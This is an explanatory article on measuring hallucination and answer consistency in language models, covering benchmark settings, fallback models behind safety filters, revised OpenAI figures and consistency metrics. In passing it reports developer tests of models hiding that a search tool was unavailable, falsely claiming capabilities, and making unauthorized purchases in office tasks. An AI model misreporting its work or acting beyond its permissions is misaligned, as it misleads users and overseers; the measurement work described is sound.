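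The published statistics don't fit well with Vectara's suspicion that R1 wrote many borderline summaries, which HHEM's threshold of 0.5 then turned into a large difference. R1's HHEM scores had a standard deviation of 0.23. It would have been about 0.17 if the flagged summaries had all scored just under 0.5 and the rest had clustered around 0.9, as V3's did. Some of R1's summaries must have scored far below 0.5, so HHEM and the language models probably disagreed about more than borderline summaries.

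OpenAI's own figures from April 2025 strengthened the belief. They come from PersonQA, an OpenAI test made of questions about people, with answers from public sources. OpenAI published them in the system card for o3 and o4-mini (the document on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model).

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
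| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

All three models reason before they answer, so this comparison can't show what reasoning does, though people often cite it as evidence against reasoning models. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims than o1, and so makes more right and more wrong ones, while o4-mini is smaller and has less knowledge. If both columns are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 63%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, so only about 41% of its additional answers were right. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini also reasons, yet it gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

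A fair test of how reasoning affects results would change only the reasoning. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model but trained them differently afterwards. Even two modes of one model can be tested under different settings. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for models that don't reason and usually to 0.6 for those that do. It also caps output at 16,384 tokens for models that don't reason, while reasoning models get as much as the developer allows.

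The general claim is therefore wrong, though it holds in some cases. More effort helped GPT-5 on short news summaries and made little difference to the Claude models on factual recall. Carbon gave more wrong answers at higher effort on the same kind of recall question. On Vectara's longer documents, most of the models that did badly were reasoning models, but nobody has published a comparison on those documents that varies only the effort. Whether a model reasons seems to matter less than how readily its training has taught it to answer when unsure or to add detail to a summary.

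### Web search

Search makes short factual questions very easy, and GPT-5 scored 95% on SimpleQA with it. Longer answers improve less. In the HalluHard conversations described earlier, Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60% without search and about 30% with it. The rate with search was the lowest in their study, although Opus had ranked behind GPT-5.2 when neither could search. Many of the remaining errors were claims that went beyond what the cited page supported. With search, much of the task was to report sources accurately rather than recall facts, and a model may be better at one than the other.

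Search can also fail without the tester noticing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final reply didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. A tester who switched search on and didn't check the logs could mistake such replies for answers based on web pages.

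### Instructions and surrounding software

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or business places before the user's message. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with and without a system prompt that told them when to stop and ask for approval. The test counted harmful side effects, such as unauthorized purchases, rather than hallucinations. Without the instructions, the failure rate was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. With them, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 7.2% for Luna, which reversed the order of the two models. Astra's rate hardly changed, going from 3.4% to 3.0%.

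The same could happen with instructions to decline when unsure. OpenAI's products contain a standard prompt meant to stop models from misreporting their work, but OpenAI left the prompt out when testing for false reports. That is reasonable for studying the model, but it makes the result a poor guide to what ChatGPT users will see.

The harness, the software that passes tools and messages to the model, can matter even more. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. In this test, models have to work out unfamiliar game-like environments. A limit on the number of steps can have a similar effect. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on a hacking test to a 300-turn limit in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and gives 11.5%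 for similar settings under which the model hit fewer limits.

Two testers can run the same test differently. For GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about long documents, Artificial Analysis itself extracts the text and adds page images. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original file to the model developer's document reader. The two also use different graders, and Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable.

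### When another model answers

Claude Fable 5.2's leading entry on the AA-Omniscience board is labelled "Max, Default Fallback". "Max" is the reasoning effort. "Default Fallback" refers to Anthropic's safety filters, which screen requests to the Fable models for subjects such as hacking and biology. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model can answer instead, and the label presumably means that Artificial Analysis let Anthropic's standard replacement do so.

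Artificial Analysis labelled the replacement "Opus 4.8 Fallback" on an earlier board. Anthropic now sends blocked requests about biology, chemistry and building advanced language models to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. A score listed for Fable can therefore include answers from three models.

The switch is automatic in Anthropic's apps but not in the API, the programming interface that most testers use. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked API request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, and the developer has to arrange the retry. Some testing tools make refusals look the same as real failures. For example, in Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a refusal typically scores zero by default.

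*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 twice in June 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model got 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but got 55.56% and came 94th when refusals counted as failures. The same change lowered its score by only 0.2 points on Vals AI's overall index, which contains few blocked subjects.

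Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch at maximum effort, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and the filters rerouted about 8% of tasks. The Decoder reported that these were mainly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, and that Anthropic expected the filters to affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The first figure is a share of tasks and the second a share of sessions, and test questions contain more science than ordinary conversations do.

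In a hallucination test, turning off the fallback model, which answers questions the filters block, can make a model look more careful. Suppose the filters block eight of 100 questions. The main model gets 73 of the other 92 right and 11 wrong, and declines eight. The fallback model gets five of the blocked questions right and two wrong, and declines one. Turning the fallback off therefore lowers the number of wrong answers from 13 to 11, but it also lowers the number of right answers from 78 to 73.

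| Blocked questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | AA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback model answers | 78 | 13 | 9 | 65 | 59% |
| Count as abstentions | 73 | 11 | 16 | 62 | 41% |

The main model gave the same answers both times. Without the fallback, its AA hallucination rate is 18 points lower and its net score is slightly worse. Search might widen the gap, because a page the model finds can trigger a block too: Anthropic also screens what the model reads, including web results and files.

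Leaving out blocked tasks can also distort a comparison. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI also noted that Fable's result excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The real gap could be larger or smaller, depending on how hard those nine tasks were.

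### Versions, apps and silent updates

A model in an app can differ from the model with the same name in the API. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are for the version in the API and in two of its work products. OpenAI says the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is "slightly different". For two other tests, the scores listed under Claude Fable are those of Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

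Models can also change while people are testing them. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained about confusing replies and unfinished tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If so, those reviewers and the first customers used different models under the same name. After launch, a developer can update the model or adjust its filters. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Someone who copies the old figure from one document and the new figure from another may record an improvement that is partly due to a change of version or test.

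### How developers measure their own models

In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark probably counts false claims about what the model can do, such as saying that it has sent an email when it has no access to email, rather than factual errors such as wrong dates. OpenAI put the test under alignment, and the ratio between the two scores almost exactly matches its statement in the same announcement that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities in what it called a capability-hallucination evaluation.

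OpenAI reports factual errors separately, using real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It measures how often the new reply contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better than Sol on both, especially at very low reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use. The selection could also favor Astra, the newer model, if some of the flagged mistakes were Sol's, because Sol would then be retested on questions it had already failed. OpenAI kept this kind of test for GPT-6.1 Terra, according to the contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

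The unit being counted also affects the result. AIgazine reported from an earlier OpenAI system card that GPT-5.2 in thinking mode made incorrect claims in 0.8% of cases, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. On HalluHard, the same model had an average hallucination rate of 54% without search. Any of these three figures could reasonably be called GPT-5.2's hallucination rate.

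*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, describes how the company tested recall with three sets of factual questions that models had to answer without search or other tools. Anthropic separately tracked input hallucinations in an automated review of the model's behavior. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the model behind Fable 5.1, declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score.

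Artificial Analysis (2026) saw nearly the same change in the public versions. Fable 5 got 65.4% of the old AA-Omniscience questions right and about 22.0% wrong, and Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right and about 23.8% wrong. The two increases cancel out in the net score, but the AA hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. A reader who saw only that rate could conclude that hallucination had become much worse.

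Neither Google's FACTS Score nor the SimpleQA accuracy that the company headlined for Gemini 3 separates a wrong answer from a declined one.

| Published measure | Material | What lowers the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | probably tasks that invite claims about the model's abilities | a false claim about those abilities |
| OpenAI's flagged conversations | real chats in which an earlier model made a mistake | any factual error in the reply |
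| Anthropic's net accuracy | factual questions without search | wrong answers, offset by right ones |
| Google's FACTS Score | recall, search, images and documents | any reply that is not accurate |

No formula converts one of these into another. To compare the three companies' models, someone has to run them all on the same test.

Developers can also choose the best effort level for each test. OpenAI states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort" and does not always give the level. This could produce a pair of accuracy and hallucination scores that no user can get at any single effort level. For example, Google could truthfully advertise 58% accuracy and a 4% AA hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, although the first figure came from high effort and the second from medium effort.

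### OpenAI's changes to the Astra figures

OpenAI published the Astra announcement on September 3, 2026, withdrew it and put it back online the same afternoon. Forlini compared archived copies. In the copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m., Astra's hallucination figure was 4.2% and Sol's was 12.2%. By 5:20 p.m. they were 2% and 9.4%. When Fortune published its report the next evening, both models' figures were back at their original values.

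Other figures changed too. Fable 5.1's score on a hard mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and back to 87.8% in a later version of OpenAI's page. Some changes helped competitors, with two Claude models gaining between one and two points on a health test.

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of how the available models perform. Noise of that size is plausible for a score of 83%, but it is large for a score of 4.2%. The change from 4.2% to 2% halved Astra's rate, and Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times. Both models' rates fell by two to three points and later went back up, which suggests that OpenAI changed the test or its grading, or used different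 runs, rather than that Astra improved.

Outsiders can't check this because the system card gives hardly any details of the internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items, Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune. The change from 4.2% to 2% would be 11 replies if the test had 500 items, but 1,100 if it had 50,000, which is far too many to put down to chance. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that works on data and evaluation, said that late changes are common because the model, its settings and the grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score.

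Some system cards list corrections to the results they report. Anthropic added such a list to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. One correction changed the effort level behind a result from max to high, and another replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several charts. OpenAI's system card for Astra has a similar list, in which OpenAI reports correcting a misconfigured health test. The corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7, while the launch announcement gives 63.4%.

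### What a repeatable result has to state

Another tester needs enough detail to run the same model in the same way. As an example, the table gives these details for Claude Fable 5.2's top entry on the AA-Omniscience board, with settings from Artificial Analysis' published methodology.

| Detail | Fable 5.2's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and where the tester reached it | Claude Fable 5.2, through the API |
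| Reasoning effort | max |
| Fallback | default |
| Search and other tools | none |
| Instructions | a fixed prompt that lets the model decline |
| Temperature | 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value |
| Output limit | the most the developer allows |
| Failed requests | up to 30 retries, then a manual review |
| Questions | version 1.1, with 3,000 questions |
| Answers per question | one |
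| Grader | GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort |
| Formula | correct minus incorrect, abstentions zero |

This is more than most developers disclose about their own hallucination tests. A complete record would also include the date of the run, the exact model version if the developer numbers its versions, and the share of questions that the fallback model answered. For a test with search on, it would include the name of the search engine and copies of the pages the model read, since those pages can change before anyone repeats the test.

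## How answer consistency is measured and what it says about truth

Artificial Analysis asked Claude Fable 5.2 each AA-Omniscience question only once, so the results can't show how often Fable would repeat an answer. Measuring that requires asking each question several times. Testers commonly measure consistency in four ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Repeating, rewording, reordering and pushing back

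The simplest test is to repeat the exact prompt in a new conversation. A tester might ask ten times what year the Port Ellery lighthouse changed from oil to electric light and count how often the model's answer is 1931.

In a rewording test, the model gets the same question in different words, such as "When did Port Ellery's lighthouse stop burning oil and switch to electricity?" This is closer to real use, because two customers rarely type the same sentence. But a careless rewording can change the question. "When did the lighthouse get electricity?" may have a different right answer if the keeper's kitchen had electric light before the lamp did.

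Testers can also shuffle the options of a multiple-choice question or translate the question. A model that always picks option B gives the same answer every time to a repeated question, and testers can tell that it ignores the content only by shuffling the options. Translation changes more than the form of the question, since a model may have seen far more text about a subject in one language than in another.

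In a pushback test, the tester challenges the model's answer in the same conversation. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the replies "Think again", "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong". In one version a reworded question follows the challenge, so a changed answer could come from the pressure or from the new wording.

A changed answer can be an improvement in this test. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and changes 15 answers when the user asks whether it is sure. If 12 changes correct a mistake and three introduce one, accuracy rises to 89%. If those numbers are reversed, accuracy falls to 71%. The model kept 85% of its answers in both cases, so a pushback test should report corrections and new mistakes separately.

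Zhang and colleagues compared repeating a request with rewording it, using their 30 contract statements. When they sent one request format twelve times, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label every time on all 30 statements and Claude Sonnet 5 on 29. When they sent four formats three times each, Gemini's labels all matched on 27 statements and Sonnet's on 23. Although Sonnet was less consistent with the mixed formats, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 85% compared with 83% for the single format.

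### Why answers vary at temperature 0

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains that this happens mainly because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The usual explanation had been that a chip runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this plays no part in a typical model's replies.

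Batch size can change a model's reply because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A chip splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the model's probabilities shift very slightly. The shift rarely matters unless two tokens are almost equally probable. It can then change which token is more probable, and the rest of the reply may differ.

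The lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", which are both true because Queens is part of New York City.

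After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34%. A tester who runs an open model can accept the slowdown, but one who uses a company's API can't control how busy the server is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that many reasoning models don't let the user set the temperature.

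### Four measures of agreement

Once the tester has several answers to each question, there are several ways to turn them into a score.

Majority agreement is the share of runs that gave the model's most common answer to a question, averaged over all questions. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly picked runs of the same question gave the same answer. Unanimity is the share of questions on which every run gave the same answer.

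Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The tester groups answers that mean the same thing and works out

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum runs over all the groups. It is 0 when every answer means the same thing and 1 when the answers split evenly between two meanings. With more meanings it can go higher. Lower values mean more consistent answers.

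Suppose a tester asks three models the same set of questions, repeating each question ten times. Model A splits 8–2 between two answers on every question. Model B gives the same answer all ten times on 60% of the questions and splits 5–5 on the rest. Model C splits 9–1 on every question.

| Model | Majority agreement | Pairwise agreement | Unanimity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 0% | 0.72 |
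| B | 80% | 78% | 60% | 0.40 |
| C | 90% | 80% | 0% | 0.47 |

Ten runs make 45 pairs of answers. With an 8–2 split, 28 pairs agree on the common answer and one pair agrees on the rare one, for a total of 29 out of 45, or 64%. With a 5–5 split, 20 pairs agree, or 44%. Model B has full agreement on 60% of the questions and 44% agreement on the other 40%, for an average of 78%.

A and B tie on majority agreement, although B is far ahead on every other measure. C beats B on majority and pairwise agreement but does worse on unanimity and entropy, so a tester could truthfully call either B or C the most consistent model. Someone who needs the same answer from every branch office would prefer B for the 60% of questions it always answers the same way, provided they can identify those questions. C is better for someone who asks each question once and wants the model's usual answer.

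Unanimity also depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will be unanimous on about 73% of questions with three runs, but on only about 35% with ten. Unanimity rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

The agreement expected by chance also depends on the number of possible answers. Two coin flips agree half the time, so 50% pairwise agreement is no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, but it would be far above chance on questions about birthdays. Krippendorff's alpha, which the FaithBench team used for its annotators, corrects for chance agreement. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models answered survey questions in the role of described people, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. On one of the two questions, Claude Sonnet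 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both had an alpha of 0.97, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had 0.60. An alpha of 0.97 shows that a model's answers were very consistent across runs, but the real people might have answered differently.

### Getting it right every time

None of these four measures depends on whether the answers are right. Pass^k does, because it is the probability that a model succeeds in all of k attempts. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that it gets the question right eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Developers more often quote pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is almost 100% for the same model in eight attempts.

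To estimate pass^k from n recorded runs with c successes, testers divide the number of ways to choose k successful runs by the number of ways to choose any k runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), which tests agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. There is one way to choose eight successful runs and 45 ways to choose any eight runs, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That interpretation is too pessimistic. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The formula is accurate on average over many tasks, but it can be far off on a single task.

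A model with an average success rate of 90% can also have a pass^8 well above 43%. If it always gets nine questions out of ten right and always gets the tenth wrong, its pass^8 is 90%. If attempts are independent, 43% is the minimum, and the model scores that low only when it has the same chance of success on every question. In the example above, suppose the most common answer is always right, and one of the two answers is right on B's evenly split questions. C's accuracy is then 90% and B's is 80%, but the estimated pass^8 is 20% for C and 60% for B.

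*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives an example of how much repeating a test can matter. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 of its solvable problems in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once, but only 16 all three times. With a single run per problem, the two models' margins of error overlapped. In the same study, Claude Opus 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappeared in a new round of testing. Either the served model had changed or it varied more than the three earlier runs had shown.

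Rabanser and colleagues instead score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. All of them were only modestly consistent, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. One explanation they suggest is that larger models can attempt a task in more ways. But smaller models could also score well because they fail more consistently, and the score can't separate the two explanations. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem with a simpler count of the tasks an agent solved always, sometimes and never.

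### What repetition studies have found

In *Unstable Intelligence* (2025), a widely reported study, Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and three colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research was true or false. They gave it the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini, a small model, in 2025.

| Result over ten runs | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
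|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong every time | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |

Washington State University's press release *AI gets a D* calls ChatGPT inconsistent and reports that it "consistently estimated" 73% of statements. But 73% is the share it got right all ten times. GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the hypotheses, including the 13.9% it always got wrong.

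The study also shows that a model can be consistent because it favors one answer. GPT-5 mini was right about only 16% of the hypotheses that the original research had failed to support, because it said "true" to most of them. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which is possible only if at least 76% of the hypotheses had support. A program that always replied "true" would therefore have been right at least 76% of the time, with perfect consistency.

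In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 270 requests for advice that users had sent to chat models. They ran each request ten times. Language models scored the quality of the replies and picked out the sentences that covered the points a good answer should include. A smaller model then checked all 45 pairs of runs to see whether the sentences from one run implied those from the other. A request counted as consistent if the average score was above 0.5.

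| Model | Requests answered consistently | Average quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 ranked first on consistency and last on quality. It led GPT-5.5 on consistency by only one request, 263 to 262, so the two are effectively tied. The commercial models had web search turned on, and different search results may account for some of their variation.

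Even good replies sometimes contradicted each other. In two runs, Claude's answers on whether HTTPS makes a website safe both scored at least 9 for quality. One said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a check on the domain, and the other said that it guarantees only encryption.

Answers to open-ended tasks vary much more. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked each model ten times to find the main themes in customer complaints and requests. They measured theme churn, which is 0 if two runs list the same themes and 1 if they have none in common. Churn averaged 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,000 records. If each run listed five themes, only about one would match a theme in another run. A manager who asked for the top complaints twice could get two quite different lists from the same data.

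Bagal and colleagues' own system reduced the churn to 0.10 with the same model. It sorts the records into fixed categories before anyone asks a question, so much of its stability comes from looking up stored labels. If a label is wrong, the system will repeat the mistake every time. The team says it measured stability, not correctness.

### What happens when the wording or order changes

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 mostly older models on reworded questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new versions, and two automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions judged that 92% to 98% of the pairs had exactly the same meaning.

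Rewording the SimpleQA questions barely changed GPT-4.1's average accuracy, which was 38.3% in the original wording and 37.4% over all wordings, because the model lost about as many correct answers through rewording as it gained. It got only 25.0% of the questions right in every wording. On 29.7% of the questions, its answers to the different versions received different labels, for example right for one and wrong for another.

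Steady total scores are therefore weak evidence that individual answers stayed the same. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), scores from five runs of the whole test differed by at most 1.6 points, but many answers could still have changed between runs.

The 29.7% could understate or overstate the effect of wording. It could be too low because Faghih and colleagues labeled each SimpleQA reply only as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that gave two different wrong answers, such as 1934 and 1927, counted as consistent. It could be too high because some answers would have changed without any rewording. The team used settings meant to remove randomness, but batch effects can remain. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much the outputs of two small models varied at temperature 0, with both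 identical and altered prompts. About 24% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs were distinct with identical prompts, and 57% with altered prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. A rewording test needs repeats of identical prompts to separate the effect of wording from other variation.

Faghih and colleagues also tested whether rewording could improve answers, by having a model write several versions of a question before answering it. Accuracy rose for six of seven models, but the models declined to answer less often and made more mistakes. On a subset of SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. The net score improved for only two of the seven models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o was the one model whose accuracy fell.

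Reordering the options on a multiple-choice test can change a model's most common answer to many of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) put 48 hard science questions to two OpenAI models, 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer was the same in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, although there were four options. Fifty identical answers in one order could therefore reflect a preference for a position. These models are more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but a multiple-choice consistency test has to shuffle the options to show whether they do.

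### When different words mean the same thing

To measure agreement, the tester has to decide which replies count as the same. Comparing exact text is easy but nearly useless for anything longer than a name or a number. In the Feynman test, two replies picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical, although all 1,000 gave the same date of birth and compatible birthplaces. *Ask Again* (2026) found that at most 0.062% of pairs of replies from ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity to the same question had identical text, though the answers they listed were often similar.

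Scoring answers by similarity of meaning solves that problem but can hide important disagreements. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) repeated questions about bird flu 30 times and reworded each of them five ways. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is the maximum, and the study calls both models stable sources of information. But two long replies that agree on almost everything else would still be very similar overall if they disagreed about whether a vaccine exists, which is the difference a reader would care about most.

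Kim and colleagues tried both approaches on 50 pairs of replies and found that checking whether one reply implied the other matched their own judgment better. But that method has trouble with replies that differ in precision. "1931" implies "the early 1930s", but not the other way around. A rule that requires each reply to imply the other therefore counts them as different answers, even though they don't contradict each other.

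An app may use a different model from one run to the next. *Ask Again* recorded the model label when the service supplied one, which Perplexity never did. The label varied between replies in 101 of the 1,200 sets of repeated questions, and nearly all of those sets came from Gemini.

### Using disagreement to detect hallucinations

Answers that contradict each other can't all be right, as with the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this idea to detect likely hallucinations without an answer key or access to the model's internals. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes the steps. The model first writes a main reply at temperature 0, then several more at temperature 1. The method splits the main reply into sentences and compares each one with the other replies,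 for example by asking a language model whether they support it. A sentence that the other replies contradict or don't mention gets a high score for likely hallucination.

Suppose the main reply states that the Port Ellery lighthouse went electric in 1931 and that a keeper named Amos Reed threw the switch. If nine of ten further replies also give 1931 but each names a different keeper, the method flags the keeper's name but not the year.

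Semantic entropy, as Farquhar and co-authors presented it in *Nature* in 2024, measures uncertainty over the meanings of whole answers. Earlier measures used the model's probabilities for the words themselves. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains that such a measure rises when a model has several ways of phrasing one correct answer, which doesn't indicate a problem. Semantic entropy groups those phrasings together, so only differences in meaning raise it. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the method detects some hallucinations and also works on new kinds of questions.

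The hallucinations a consistency check can detect are what Farquhar and co-authors call confabulations, arbitrary errors that change each time the model answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an error that recurs however the tester words the question.

Tan and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors and errors that vary. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They then calculated the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% for guessing. For errors that varied, the chance was 82% to 92%, depending on the model and the questions. For self-consistent errors it was 36% to 54%, about the same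 as guessing and often worse.

This is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues picked out the errors on which the model's answers always agreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement. It does worse than guessing at detecting these errors because they hardly vary, while correct answers sometimes vary a little. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are.

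### How many errors repeat

Several studies have enough data to estimate this.

| Model | Questions | Runs | Share of errors that came back every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | reading comprehension | 10 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | contract statements | 12 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | contract statements | 12 | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | true-or-false hypotheses | 10 | 70% |
| Luna Decisions | medical multiple choice | 3 | 100% |

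The Llama figure comes from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) and counts only identical replies, so the share with the same meaning could be higher. The two contract figures are derived from a larger set of 93 statements that Zhang and colleagues also used. Luna Decisions, one of 13 models in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), gave the same 1,134 right answers and the same 137 wrong ones in all three runs.

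The shares are not directly comparable, because the number of runs differs and because errors repeat more easily when there are few possible answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer. Still, repeating the question would miss a large part of the errors in every row but the first.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) argues that a majority vote can't fix leading models' errors on the American law school admission test, because the models usually repeat them five times out of five. But in the paper's own results, a majority vote over five answers fixed nearly two thirds of GPT-5's errors. GPT-5's first answer was right on 97.3% of 1,037 practice questions, which leaves about 28 errors, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. The paper calls this a recovery of only 18 out of 1,037, which counts all the questions rather than just the errors.

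Repeating a question can still help a user spot unreliable answers. Based on figures that Cicek and colleagues published, GPT-5 mini was right on 84% of the hypotheses where it gave the same answer all ten times, and in about 54% of its answers to the hypotheses where its answers varied. Since the choice was between true and false, 54% is barely better than chance. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to discard an answer, but ten identical answers add little confidence, because the model was right 80% of the time overall.

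Consistent answers are also more likely to be correct from some models than from others. When a model gave a contract statement the same label all twelve times, Sonnet 5 was right on 70 of 76 statements (92%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 66 of 77 (86%). Jev, which was unanimous most often, was right on 67 of 84 (80%). If a user trusted only unanimous answers, the error rate among those answers would be more than twice as high with Jev as with Sonnet.

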